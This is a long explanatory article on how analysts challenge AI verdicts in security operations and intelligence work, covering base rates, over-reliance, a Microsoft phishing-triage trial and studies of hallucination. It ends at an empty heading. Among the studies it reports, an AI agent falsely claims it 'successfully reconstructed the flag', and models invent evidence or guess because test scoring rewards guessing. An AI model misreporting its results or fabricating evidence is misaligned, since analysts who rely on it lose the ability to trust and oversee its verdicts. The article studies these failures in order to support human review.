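# Adversarial Review of AI Security Conclusions and How Analysts Are Trained for It

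## What an AI security conclusion is and how it can be challenged

Adversarial review is an attempt to show that a conclusion is wrong before anyone acts on it. In security work, the conclusion now often comes from an AI system. A human analyst receives a finished answer, usually with an explanation and a stated level of certainty, and has to decide whether to rely on it. The answer may be a single line about a computer alert in a security operations centre, or several pages of argument about a foreign government in an intelligence agency.

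### Alert triage

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates signs of attack. It works from telemetry, the logs and other records that computers and networks produce about their own activity. Detection software compares the telemetry with rules and raises an alert when something matches, such as a burst of failed logins. Alert triage means deciding whether to close an alert or investigate it further. Tier-1 analysts do this first and escalate whatever they cannot dismiss to more specialised colleagues.

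Most alerts are harmless, partly because organisations write broad rules to avoid missing attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes analysts who process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises. In the paper's test set of 1,247 alerts, one rule fired 433 times on successful logins to a mail server, and none of those alerts belonged to an attack. An analyst still has to check the local context to know that. Escalating harmless activity wastes time, but closing an alert about a real attack is a worse mistake because the alert may get no further review.

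The volume of alerts is the main argument for using AI. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production in their SOC and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. The survey also found that 55% of alerts are never investigated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate every alert. These figures deserve some suspicion because the survey came from Dropzone AI, which sells systems for this work. But if the 55% is even roughly right, the realistic alternative to an imperfect AI verdict is often no investigation.

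### Written intelligence assessments

In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence as delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to collect and interpret what they cannot observe themselves. The service often gives them a written assessment. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* explains how the United States produces one formal kind, the National Intelligence Estimate. Officials circulate terms of reference that define the major issues, one or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the intelligence agencies then coordinate the text, which can take a long time. Agencies that disagree can record their views in the text or in footnotes.

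The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* points out that the finished document does not include the alternative hypotheses the analyst considered or the source biases they weighed. Anyone who wants to challenge the conclusion has to do so without seeing what the analyst considered and rejected.

Intelligence agencies also use AI for this work. The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* noted in 2024 that the FBI was using AI to help evaluate and prioritise tips. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". This is hard to reconcile with AI helping to draft key judgments, which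 are the conclusions of an assessment. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement.

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal, argues that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may give them too much weight. This is a form of over-reliance, which means accepting an AI verdict that the analyst should have rejected.

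### How a language-model agent reaches a verdict

An agent here is a language model connected to tools, such as a search over an organisation's logs. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) built one simple enough to follow step by step. Their test alert contained only the words "Suspicious behaviour", so the system had to find everything else.

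1. A fixed query summarises the network logs: how many events and alerts there are, which alert types are most common, and which addresses appear most.
2. The model receives the alert and this overview. It picks up to four ready-made database queries, may write one more, and supplies keywords for a search of the plain-text logs.
3. A second call to the model condenses the results into a summary.
4. A third call receives the summary and returns one of four answers: malicious, benign, uncertain, or requires further investigation. The fourth answer sends the case back to step 2, and the loop can run at most twice.

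Eilertsen and colleagues found that the same models gave significantly more accurate verdicts with this procedure than without it. They used small, cheap models and logs from two 30-minute windows, so the result is better evidence that the procedure helps than of how accurate a current product would be. The final call also works from the summary alone, so if step 3 drops an important log line, step 4 cannot recover it.

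Another design, a prototype in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), adds information about how important the affected machine is and whether the activity matches known threats, then returns "escalate" or "close" with a rationale. It was right on all six test alerts, but six is too few to establish much.

### False benign verdicts, false alarms and base rates

The AI system's answer on a case is its verdict. A false benign verdict classifies a real attack as harmless (a false negative). A false alarm classifies harmless activity as an attack (a false positive). SOC staff also use "false positive" for an original alert that was raised on harmless activity, which can confuse newcomers. A benign verdict from the AI therefore classifies the alert as a false positive, and if that verdict is wrong, the AI has made a false negative.

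How often each error occurs depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases that are real attacks. In the test set from Tsegai and colleagues, 225 of the 1,247 alerts were attack-related, a base rate of 18%. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 5.8% of AI-related alerts were classified as genuine security risks (a looser category than attacks) and 94.1% as noise.

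When most alerts are harmless, a bad system can still have high accuracy. A program that answered "benign" to every alert in the 1,247-alert set would be right 82% of the time and would miss every attack. A low base rate of attacks also makes individual verdicts hard to interpret. Suppose 10,000 alerts include 100 attacks, and an AI system catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless alerts. It will flag 95 attacks and 495 harmless alerts, so only about 16% of its "malicious" verdicts will be right. Its "benign" verdicts will be right 9,405 times out of 9,410. An analyst who challenges those benign verdicts at random to find the five missed attacks will confirm nearly 1,900 verdicts, on average, for each attack found.

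### The five parts of a conclusion

In an invented case, a company's backup account sends 40 GB of data to an address outside the company at 02:10. Detection software raises an alert, an AI agent investigates, and the analyst on duty receives the verdict "benign, scheduled backup, 95% confident". If the verdict is right, the analyst should close the alert. But if somebody used a stolen password to take the data, closing the alert will hide the theft.

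An AI security conclusion has five parts that can fail: the claim, the evidence for it, the reasoning that connects the two, the assumptions, and the stated confidence. US intelligence agencies hold their analysts to much the same distinctions. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, directs analysts to distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgments. It defines assumptions as "suppositions used to frame or support an argument" and judgments as conclusions based on information, analysis and assumptions. It also calls for clear, logical argument and an explanation of any uncertainty.

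| Part | In the backup case | The question it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The transfer is a scheduled backup and needs no action. | What else could explain this transfer? |
| Evidence | Log entries for the account, the time, the volume and the destination. | Do these records exist, and which relevant records are missing? |
| Reasoning | Backup accounts move a lot of data at night, so this is a backup. | Would the same reasoning give "benign" if a thief were using the account? |
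| Assumptions | Only the backup software uses the account, and the outside address belongs to the backup provider. | What happens to the verdict if one of these is false? |
| Confidence | 95%. | What does the number measure, and how often are verdicts with this number right? |

One part of a conclusion can be sound while another is flawed. Every log entry in the backup case could be genuine and the verdict still wrong, because a thief using the account at 02:10 would leave the same entries. Evidence that fits both explanations equally well cannot decide between them. The analyst needs disconfirming evidence, which would be unlikely if the conclusion were true, such as a backup schedule with no job near 02:10. Conversely, the transfer may be a backup even though the agent cited a schedule it never looked up. Closing the alert would then be right, but the analyst would have no good reason to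 trust the agent's next verdict.

The confidence figure is also a problem, but for a different reason: it is ambiguous. ODNI distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment, and forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. "95% confident" could mean that 95 out of 100 transfers like this one are backups, or that the agent found strong evidence about this particular transfer. An agent could give the figure in the first sense without looking anything up.

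### How adversarial review differs from other checks

Adversarial review tests a conclusion, including what it leaves unstated, while fact-checking tests statements one at a time. In the backup case, a fact-checker would confirm the account, the time and the 40 GB, find no error, and stop. An adversarial reviewer would go on to ask who owns the outside address.

An adversarial reviewer has to look for a way the verdict could be false, and accepts it only when a serious attempt to refute it has failed. In routine approval, a supervisor signing off a batch of closed alerts expects the verdicts to stand, and checks that nothing looks odd and that staff followed the procedure.

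A second opinion means asking another analyst, or another model, to answer the same question afresh. This helps when their errors are independent. Two analysts who both believe that night-time transfers from backup accounts are harmless will both miss an attack that takes this form. Tsegai and colleagues tested an automated version, which investigates an alert several times separately and decides the answer by vote, as well as methods in which a model reviews its own decision. Every approach they compared missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. Self-review often made the results worse. One method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

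The same researchers then built a system much closer to adversarial review. One agent must commit to a proposed decision, a second challenges it from a separate context, and a third weighs the proposal and the challenge against the evidence, with a stricter standard for closing an alert than for escalating it. This system missed 3.1% of attack-related alerts, but it escalated 18.4% of all alerts to humans, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other approaches. The result is encouraging, but the new system differed from the others in several ways, so the experiment does not show how much the challenge itself helped. The range of attacks was also narrow, with 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts coming from two sorts of web-server scanning. Finally, the challenger was a model, so the experiment does not show how well a human would do in that role.

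Security teams also use "adversarial" to describe attacks in which testers feed an AI model crafted inputs to find weaknesses. These tests examine how a system behaves in general. Adversarial review concerns one verdict on one case, and an analyst can do it without access to the model's internals.

### Where the practice comes from

Intelligence analysts were challenging their own conclusions long before AI systems produced any. In devil's advocacy, an analyst makes the strongest available case against a view that colleagues hold, whether or not the analyst believes it. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, a handbook of structured techniques for analysts, justifies such methods on the grounds that information is ambiguous and the human mind is limited. Review is also a legal duty, partly because of the intelligence failure over Iraq. The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons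 programmes was badly flawed, and the National Intelligence University (NIU) lists it among the estimates that used confidence language without explaining it. That estimate and the 9/11 attacks prompted Congress to include rules on analysis in the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which requires regular reviews of finished intelligence products by a person or body not directly involved in producing them. Reviewers are to check, among other things, whether a product describes its sources properly, separates intelligence from assumptions and includes alternative analyses where appropriate. The first version of the ODNI directive followed in 2007.

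Those official reviews examine finished products to draw lessons, whereas adversarial reviewers ask similar questions before anyone acts. Asking them may not make conclusions more accurate. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* identifies three assumptions behind the directive: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the key elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that analysts have a duty to test conclusions against contradictory reports and that AI tools can now help them do so at scale, but warns that the standards can decay into a bureaucratic exercise done for show. A SOC that gives its analysts a checklist for AI verdicts runs the same risk, particularly when nearly every verdict they check is right.

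## How analysts respond to an AI verdict

The opposite of over-reliance on AI verdicts is under-reliance, or rejecting a verdict the analyst should have accepted. Medicine has examples of both. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms. It also describes other research in which people discounted correct AI advice.

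But an analyst can accept a wrong verdict without over-relying on the AI. Suppose an AI system's benign verdicts are right 95% of the time, and an analyst closes 20 alerts it marked benign without checking them. On average, one of the 20 will be an attack. If a minute's reading would have exposed it, the analyst relied on the system too much. If the attack looked like harmless activity in every record the analyst could reach, it was reasonable to defer to a system that is usually right, even though doing so will let some attacks through.

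A good measure of over-reliance compares analysts who use AI with similar analysts who judge the same cases without it. Counting the AI errors that analysts accept does not measure over-reliance.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, made this comparison with 167 professional security analysts. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent in the trial. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not, working in one of three groups:

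- **Control** (52 people) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- **Aware** (56 people) saw the agent's verdict and a short justification for each email, with the emails it had labelled malicious at the front of the queue. Bono told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its benign ones were correct.
- **Blind** (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but with no verdicts and no mention of AI.

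The emails came from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created wrong verdicts to test people on and placed these seeded errors among the real verdicts. To make each one, Bono reversed the verdict on an email and attached a plausible justification. For example, Bono gave a malicious email that imitated Microsoft 365 the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each queue had four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts, one malicious email labelled benign, and one harmless email labelled malicious.

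| Email | What the analyst answered | Control | Aware | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, labelled malicious | Malicious (right) | 82% | 88% | 6 points, not significant |
| Harmless, labelled benign | Harmless (right) | 65% | 86% | 21 points |
| Harmless, labelled malicious | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% | 6 points, not significant |
| Malicious, labelled benign | Harmless (wrong) | 17% | 46% | 29 points |

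When the AI agent wrongly labelled an attack email harmless, analysts who saw the label missed 46% of the attacks, against 17% for analysts who judged the same emails without AI. Seeing the agent's verdicts also made analysts much better at recognising harmless emails. Both results are consistent with analysts leaning towards "harmless" whenever the agent gives that label.

Malicious verdicts had much less effect. The Aware group spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group, and was not significantly more likely to accept a false malicious verdict. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they match the reported totals only if they are minutes.) Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, which is probably right, but the evidence is weak. Each person saw only one false malicious verdict, so allowing for sampling error,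 the true difference between the groups could be anywhere from about −13 to +25 points.

The 29-point gap on false benign verdicts is too large to be chance, but the verdicts may not explain all of it. In the Aware group, the attack labelled benign always came somewhere in the last 20 emails, where everything else was harmless, while in the control group it could come anywhere. People who have just read ten harmless emails in a row may stop expecting an attack, however the next one is labelled.

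The Blind group's miss rate could have shown whether the verdicts or the order caused the difference, because that group had the same order without the verdicts. A rate near 17% would suggest the verdicts were the cause, and one near 46% would suggest the order was. Bono lists a comparison with the Blind group among the trial's measurements but doesn't report the group's miss rate in the results or appendices. The paper uses the group only to work out where the productivity gains came from.

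### What deference gained and lost

Over-reliance on benign verdicts both helped and hurt accuracy, as the table shows. Of the 20 emails labelled benign, 19 were harmless. The Aware group was 21 percentage points more likely to judge each of those correctly, which comes to about four fewer false alarms per queue (19 × 0.21). It was also 29 points more likely to miss the one attack, which comes to 0.29 more missed attacks per queue. Deference therefore did net harm only if a missed attack is more than about 14 times (4 ÷ 0.29) as harmful as a false alarm.

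The trial's scoring was well below that threshold. Participants earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email, so deferring to the AI gained them about four points and lost them about 1.2. Their pay also depended on speed. Under those incentives, it was sensible for an analyst to trust the benign verdicts and move on.

Real costs are harder to estimate. A successful intrusion costs far more than 14 wasted investigations, but most missed phishing emails do not lead to an intrusion, and an employee had already reported each of these as suspicious. The figure of 14 is also rough, since sampling error alone could put it anywhere from about 5 to about 35.

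Whether deference does net harm also depends on how often benign verdicts are wrong. In the trial, one in 20 was wrong. If only one in 200 were wrong and analysts behaved in the same way, deference would do net harm only if a missed attack was worse than about 144 false alarms.

### The case for human review

The argument for having people check AI verdicts needs four premises:

1. The AI system gives some wrong verdicts.
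2. Analysts can recognise at least some of them.
3. Analysts will look closely enough to do so.
4. The errors they catch are worth the time and the new mistakes that review brings.

AI systems make mistakes, but people disagree about how many. A perfect record on 93 emails, only 11 of them malicious, is weak evidence that a system rarely misses attacks, because one that misses one attack in five would still catch all 11 about 9% of the time. According to Bono, Microsoft has measured a miss rate close to one in five on larger samples. Other products may do better. *CORTEX* (2025) cites a system that automatically closes harmless alerts with a low false-negative rate.

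### Can analysts recognise a wrong verdict?

The control group caught 83% of the attacks that carried a false benign verdict in the Aware group's queue, so a professional who looked could spot most of these errors. But the same people called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, so part of their success came from being suspicious of emails in general.

People have a clearer advantage when the answer depends on local knowledge. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners from 17 organisations about language models in the SOC. One manager described a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft and the model had no information about the backup schedule.

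Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, found something similar in a deployed system. Two of the researchers worked as analysts in a university SOC and built an AI "Companion" that investigates a ticket and drafts the closing report. Six other analysts ran 108 real tickets through it. The Companion labelled 40 of the tickets uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same alert, about a service that lets outsiders reach a private computer. The analysts knew that students on this network routinely set up such connections, but none of the Companion's tools could have provided that information.

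In general, whether a person improves on an AI system seems to depend on which of them is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It expressed differences in units of standard deviation to make results from different tasks comparable.

People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. When the human was stronger, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54.

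One of the experiments shows the pattern. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. That would explain both results, but they did not test it directly.

Results vary widely around these averages, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022–23. But the loss reappears in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), an update restricted to generative AI, in which AI agents found the studies and extracted the data. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored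 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

The phishing trial fits this pattern. Averaged over the 25 emails, the control group was right about 68% of the time and the Aware group about 83%. The agent's labels were right on 23 of the 25 emails (92%), a rate Bono set by choosing how many errors to seed. On simple accuracy, the analysts did better with the agent than without it, but worse than the agent alone.

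Studies that leave out the AI-alone comparison cannot detect this. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) reported on 148 participants who investigated two alerts, either by hand or with a product from Dropzone AI. The AI-assisted group was 22% more accurate on one alert and 29% on the other, and finished 45% and 61% faster. Dropzone supported the research, though the Alliance says the company had no influence on its content. The announcement gives no accuracy figure for the product alone and mentions no case in which the product was wrong. The study is decent evidence that a working AI system helps analysts, but it provides no evidence about whether they would notice a faulty one.

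### Will they look?

Thurner and colleagues asked their interviewees to rate five risks of using language models in a SOC. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview, above hallucination. A few interviewees admitted that they do not always verify a model's output.

One SOC manager described how this happens gradually. People use a model in daily life and it works, then they use it at work and it works there too, "so at one point, they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" The interviewees named seven causes of over-reliance:

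- lack of expertise
- growing so used to the tool that they lose the ability to check independently
- a slow drift towards uncritical acceptance
- time pressure
- fatigue
- explanations that are coherent but wrong
- a weaker sense of personal responsibility when the decision is shared with a machine

These are perceptions, and the researchers themselves had put over-reliance on the list of risks. The belief that inexperienced analysts are the most vulnerable also needs testing. In Bono's trial, people with less than a year's experience caught 8 to 9 percentage points more of the attacks, perhaps because junior staff handle more reported phishing. That result is about catching attacks in general, so it does not show that inexperienced analysts are better at resisting wrong verdicts.

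The interviewees feared missed attacks most. Earlier research on SOCs had found analysts worn down by false alarms, and one security chief described the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Most interviewees wanted models to lean towards raising false alarms and leave the final check to a person. This would reduce false benign verdicts but give analysts more alerts to read, and the interviewees had named heavy workloads as one reason people stop checking.

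Better AI may make the problem worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes an experiment in which recruiters given a higher-quality AI were less careful in reading résumés and performed worse than those given a deliberately imperfect one.

The results from the university SOC look more hopeful at first. Analysts reused the Companion's text on 91% of tickets but kept its verdict on only 67%, so they were not copying everything. They also caught a web address that the Companion had made up. Banstola and colleagues take this as some reassurance that analysts do not trust AI too much.

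But nearly all of the disagreements were over malicious verdicts. The Companion called 30 tickets malicious, and analysts changed seven of those verdicts to benign. It called 38 benign, and the published figures imply that analysts accepted all 38. They may have been right every time, since most alerts are harmless. But nobody independently established which tickets were real attacks, so the study cannot show whether analysts used good judgement or relied too much on the benign verdicts, where over-reliance is most dangerous. The analysts were also experienced, had volunteered to use the tool, and chose which tickets to give it.

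The same study suggests that analysts are more willing to check when checking is quick. At first the Companion reported its database lookups as text, and analysts would not rely on them. The researchers then had it attach a screenshot of each source page. The share of the SOC's tickets that went through the Companion rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, although other changes to the system also contributed.

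A screenshot is good protection against an invented lookup, but an AI can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real one. In one ticket, the Companion found a record of a piece of malware that the alert had cited only as an example, and reported that the malware was on the user's computer.

### Do the catches repay the time?

Reviewing AI work can be faster than doing it from scratch. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion's three heaviest users saved 30–50% of their time per ticket, even after counting time spent reading its reports. The researchers had no measured times for manual work and relied on the analysts' own estimates.

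In the phishing trial, the Aware group needed about 37 minutes to read the 20 emails labelled benign, and caught the attack among them 54% of the time. That works out to a little over an hour of reading and about five new false alarms per attack caught, which many organisations would gladly accept.

But one in 20 is a very high error rate for benign verdicts. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts, only five of 9,410 benign verdicts were wrong. At the same reading speed and catch rate, an analyst would spend about 105 hours and raise nearly 500 false alarms for each attack caught. The catch rate would probably fall too, because it is hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. Real attacks are rare in the SOCs that Tsegai and colleagues describe, so this second calculation is often the more realistic one.

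When errors are this rare, reviewing every benign verdict is impractical. An organisation could still review a small share of them, chosen because they are more likely to be wrong or would do more damage if they were.

### Microsoft's argument against reviewing benign verdicts

Bono goes further and argues that analysts should not review the agent's benign verdicts at all. Analysts agree with most of these verdicts anyway, so their review adds little protection and takes time they could spend on real threats. Under the protocol Bono calls "resolve-benign", the agent closes whatever it labels benign and analysts see only the rest.

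According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent already resolves the alerts it classifies as false alarms and leaves those it classifies as malicious open for an analyst. Microsoft also says that in most organisations more than 90% of reported emails turn out to be harmless, so this saves analysts a lot of work. For the trial's emails, Bono calculates that analysts working this way would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the figure is 3.1. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from giving analysts fewer harmless emails to read.

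Microsoft has since overstated this result. *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026), a post on the company's blog, says the agent finds "6.5 times more malicious alerts than human analysts working alone". The trial measured how many malicious emails analysts found per minute. The control group found 79% of the malicious emails, so nobody could have found 6.5 times as many in the same queue.

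The time saving is real, but the data do not support the claim that review adds little protection. The Aware group caught 54% of the attacks labelled benign, whereas nobody would catch any of them under the resolve-benign protocol. Applying the trial's percentages to its 25-email queue gives the following averages for five ways of dividing the work. The times in the last two rows are estimates.

| Who decides | Attacks missed (of 5) | False alarms (of 20) | Analyst time |
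|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts without AI | 0.9 | 7.1 | 57 min |
| The agent alone | 1.0 | 1.0 | none |
| Analysts review every verdict | 0.9 | 3.2 | 50 min |
| Analysts review only malicious verdicts (resolve-benign) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 13 min |
| Analysts review only benign verdicts | 0.5 | 3.7 | 37 min |

Microsoft's arrangement misses more attacks than the other four. The agent lets one through, and analysts overrule 12% of its correct malicious verdicts, which loses about half an attack more. Such under-reliance gets less attention than rubber-stamping, but here it did as much damage. Analysts who reviewed every verdict spent 50 minutes and missed roughly as many attacks as the agent did alone. They caught about half an attack that it had missed but dismissed about half an attack that it had found.

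On these numbers, an organisation that mainly fears missed attacks should act on the malicious verdicts and have people check the benign ones, which is the opposite of what Microsoft recommends. I would not put much weight on the exact figures, because they assume that the agent misses one attack in five and rest on one seeded error of each kind per person.

The ranking would also change with a more accurate agent or a rarer kind of attack. Bono's own estimates for resolve-benign are also simulated, because the Aware group reviewed the whole queue.

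Microsoft is right that dividing the work can be better than having people check everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 update that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, although that analysis was exploratory and cannot establish the cause. Analysts could still judge a sample of the cases the agent calls benign before seeing its answer, as the control group in effect did when it caught 83% of the attacks. They would raise more false alarms, but they would also provide an estimate of how many attacks the agent is closing as benign.

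That estimate matters more as Microsoft extends the agent, in preview, to alerts about stolen accounts and cloud systems. The trial covered only phishing emails, where an analyst can read all the evidence in two or three minutes. An attack on a cloud system can take far longer to recognise, and the agent's miss rate and the analysts' catch rate for phishing may not hold there.

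## Hallucination and invented evidence

In the backup case, the AI agent might write that the company's scheduler lists a job for 02:10 when the scheduler contains no such job. That would be a hallucination, a statement that a model presents as fact without support in its sources or in the world. Three other errors can look the same in writing, but reviewers find them in different ways.

| Error | In the backup case | What a reviewer finds |
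|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The agent cites a 02:10 backup job. | The scheduler has no such job. |
| Misquoted source | The agent cites a 02:10 backup job for this account. | The job exists, but for a different account. |
| Outdated fact | The agent says the outside address belongs to the backup provider. | It did until last month, when the company changed provider. |
| Wrong inference | The agent cites real records and concludes that the transfer is a backup. | The records are accurate, but a thief would have left the same ones. |

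People often call all four hallucinations, but a reviewer can catch only the first two just by opening the records. Catching an outdated fact also requires checking the date, and a reviewer cannot catch a wrong inference this way.

### Why models invent evidence

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucination to two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. It learns regularities such as spelling and grammar very well, but many facts follow no regularity. For instance, the names of two football clubs don't indicate whether the clubs played each other on a particular date. A model that cannot distinguish a true statement from a false one that looks just like it will sometimes produce the false one.

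The second stage is testing. Many tests give a model one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and zero by admitting ignorance, so guessing is always the better strategy. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the average score only when the model was more than 50% likely to be right. If it lost nine points, the threshold would be 90%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of existing tests, because adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

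Human preferences have a similar effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so models learn to sound sure.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof does not imply that hallucinations must be common. A model that can detect its own uncertainty can also decline to answer, and the same paper cites evidence that larger models estimate their uncertainty reasonably well, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions.

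Security work often invites guesses, because a request to find the flaw in a piece of code implies that there is one. The survey *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code. In other research, renaming variables changed a model's judgment even though the program behaved the same.

### Invented vulnerabilities and invented sources

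Strangers send the people who maintain open-source software, many of them volunteers, AI-written reports of vulnerabilities that do not exist, sometimes in the hope of a reward. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have publicly complained about them. A report can name functions that are not in the program, or cite an invented entry in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. It takes moments to generate, but a maintainer may have to read a lot of code to refute it. Maintainers can't discard every report written with AI, because models also find real flaws. The quickest check is usually to see whether the named function exists and whether the attack works when run.

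Official publications can contain invented evidence too. According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, researchers at a German university became suspicious of two reports by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and found that many of the source links did not work. In one report, 26 of the 492 footnotes were wrong. A dead link may only mean that a website has moved its pages, but one supposed link to a Microsoft page contained the name APT29, a Russian hacking group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard.

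ENISA admitted the errors and said that it had used AI only for "minor editorial revisions". If that is accurate, even light editing with AI can put false sources into a report, so someone needs to check the citations after the last edit. Readers could not have verified the statements from the sources given, although the wrong footnotes do not prove that the statements were false.

Most of the footnotes were fine, so Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, was a little unfair when he said "All it would have taken was one click." A reviewer who opened ten footnotes at random would have had a 42% chance of finding at least one of the 26 bad ones. Opening 50 would have raised the chance to 94%.

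### How often models hallucinate on security tasks

Recent studies report rates from 0% to more than 85%, largely because they set different tasks and count different errors.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026) reported hallucination rates at the low end. It tested how well five models could extract indicators of compromise, such as an attacker's network address, from code that had been scrambled or encrypted. Two models invented nothing, two invented indicators less than 0.25% of the time, and Google's Gemini did so 4.8% of the time. The invented values were overwhelmingly private addresses, which work only inside an internal network, so an analyst should be suspicious when one is presented as an attacker's external server.

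*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports the highest rates, from tests that gave models coding requests involving things that do not exist. The largest models tested made up software packages on 85% of the prompts about two popular package collections. These requests rest on a false premise, and ordinary requests would produce far fewer inventions. But false premises do come up in security work, for example when an analyst asks which known hacking group carried out an attack and none of them did.

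Larger models hallucinated less often, but the improvement was smaller than one might expect. The hallucination rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest on requests for things that are impossible in theory, and only from 88% to 61% on requests for things that could plausibly exist but don't.

Giving a model more material can also increase hallucination. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) had models write rules for software that detects network attacks. The share of rules with hallucinations rose from 2.81% to 12.91% when the prompt included example attack code. The researchers counted only two easily spotted kinds of error, made-up network addresses and unrelated CVE entries, so the full rate of factual errors was probably higher.

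A low hallucination rate may mean that a model often gave no answer. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) tested whether AI agents recommend add-on "skills" that nobody has made. GPT-5.4-mini had a hallucination rate of 6.5%, mainly because it recommended nothing on 52.5% of the prompts. The paper calls this low rate deceptive. Still, giving no answer is better than inventing one, and Kalai and colleagues want tests to stop penalizing it. A buyer comparing products needs to know both how often each model invents an answer and how often it gives none.

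An older study from Google resembles the daily work of a SOC more closely than any of these. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) worked with 18 of the company's security analysts and 50 real incidents. Analysts read the full record of an incident, then compared a colleague's summary with a model's. In 211 comparisons, they faulted the facts in the AI summary 89 times (42%) and in the human summary nine times (4%).

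The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is long out of date, so 42% is not a current rate. That figure also includes errors other than hallucination. In one summary, the model invented a claim that a project's owner was "working to improve security measures", which appeared nowhere in the record. In another, it mistook the incident's codename for the name of the malware. The model had the whole record both times, so missing information does not explain either error.

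The results were much better when analysts corrected the AI's drafts. The analysts reported making at least moderate factual corrections to 44% of the drafts. Two other analysts compared the edited summaries with the original human ones, and preferred the edited version 77% of the time and the human one 11% of the time. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but that difference could be due to chance. One analyst complained that fixing a draft with made-up facts took longer than starting again.

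A statement's tone is a poor guide to whether it was invented. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes tests in which a model working on a hacking exercise wrote that its script had "successfully reconstructed the flag", the secret string that proves success, but the flag was invalid. In the Google study, one analyst complained of "many hallucinations" in a summary that a human colleague had written.

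### The West Midlands Police case

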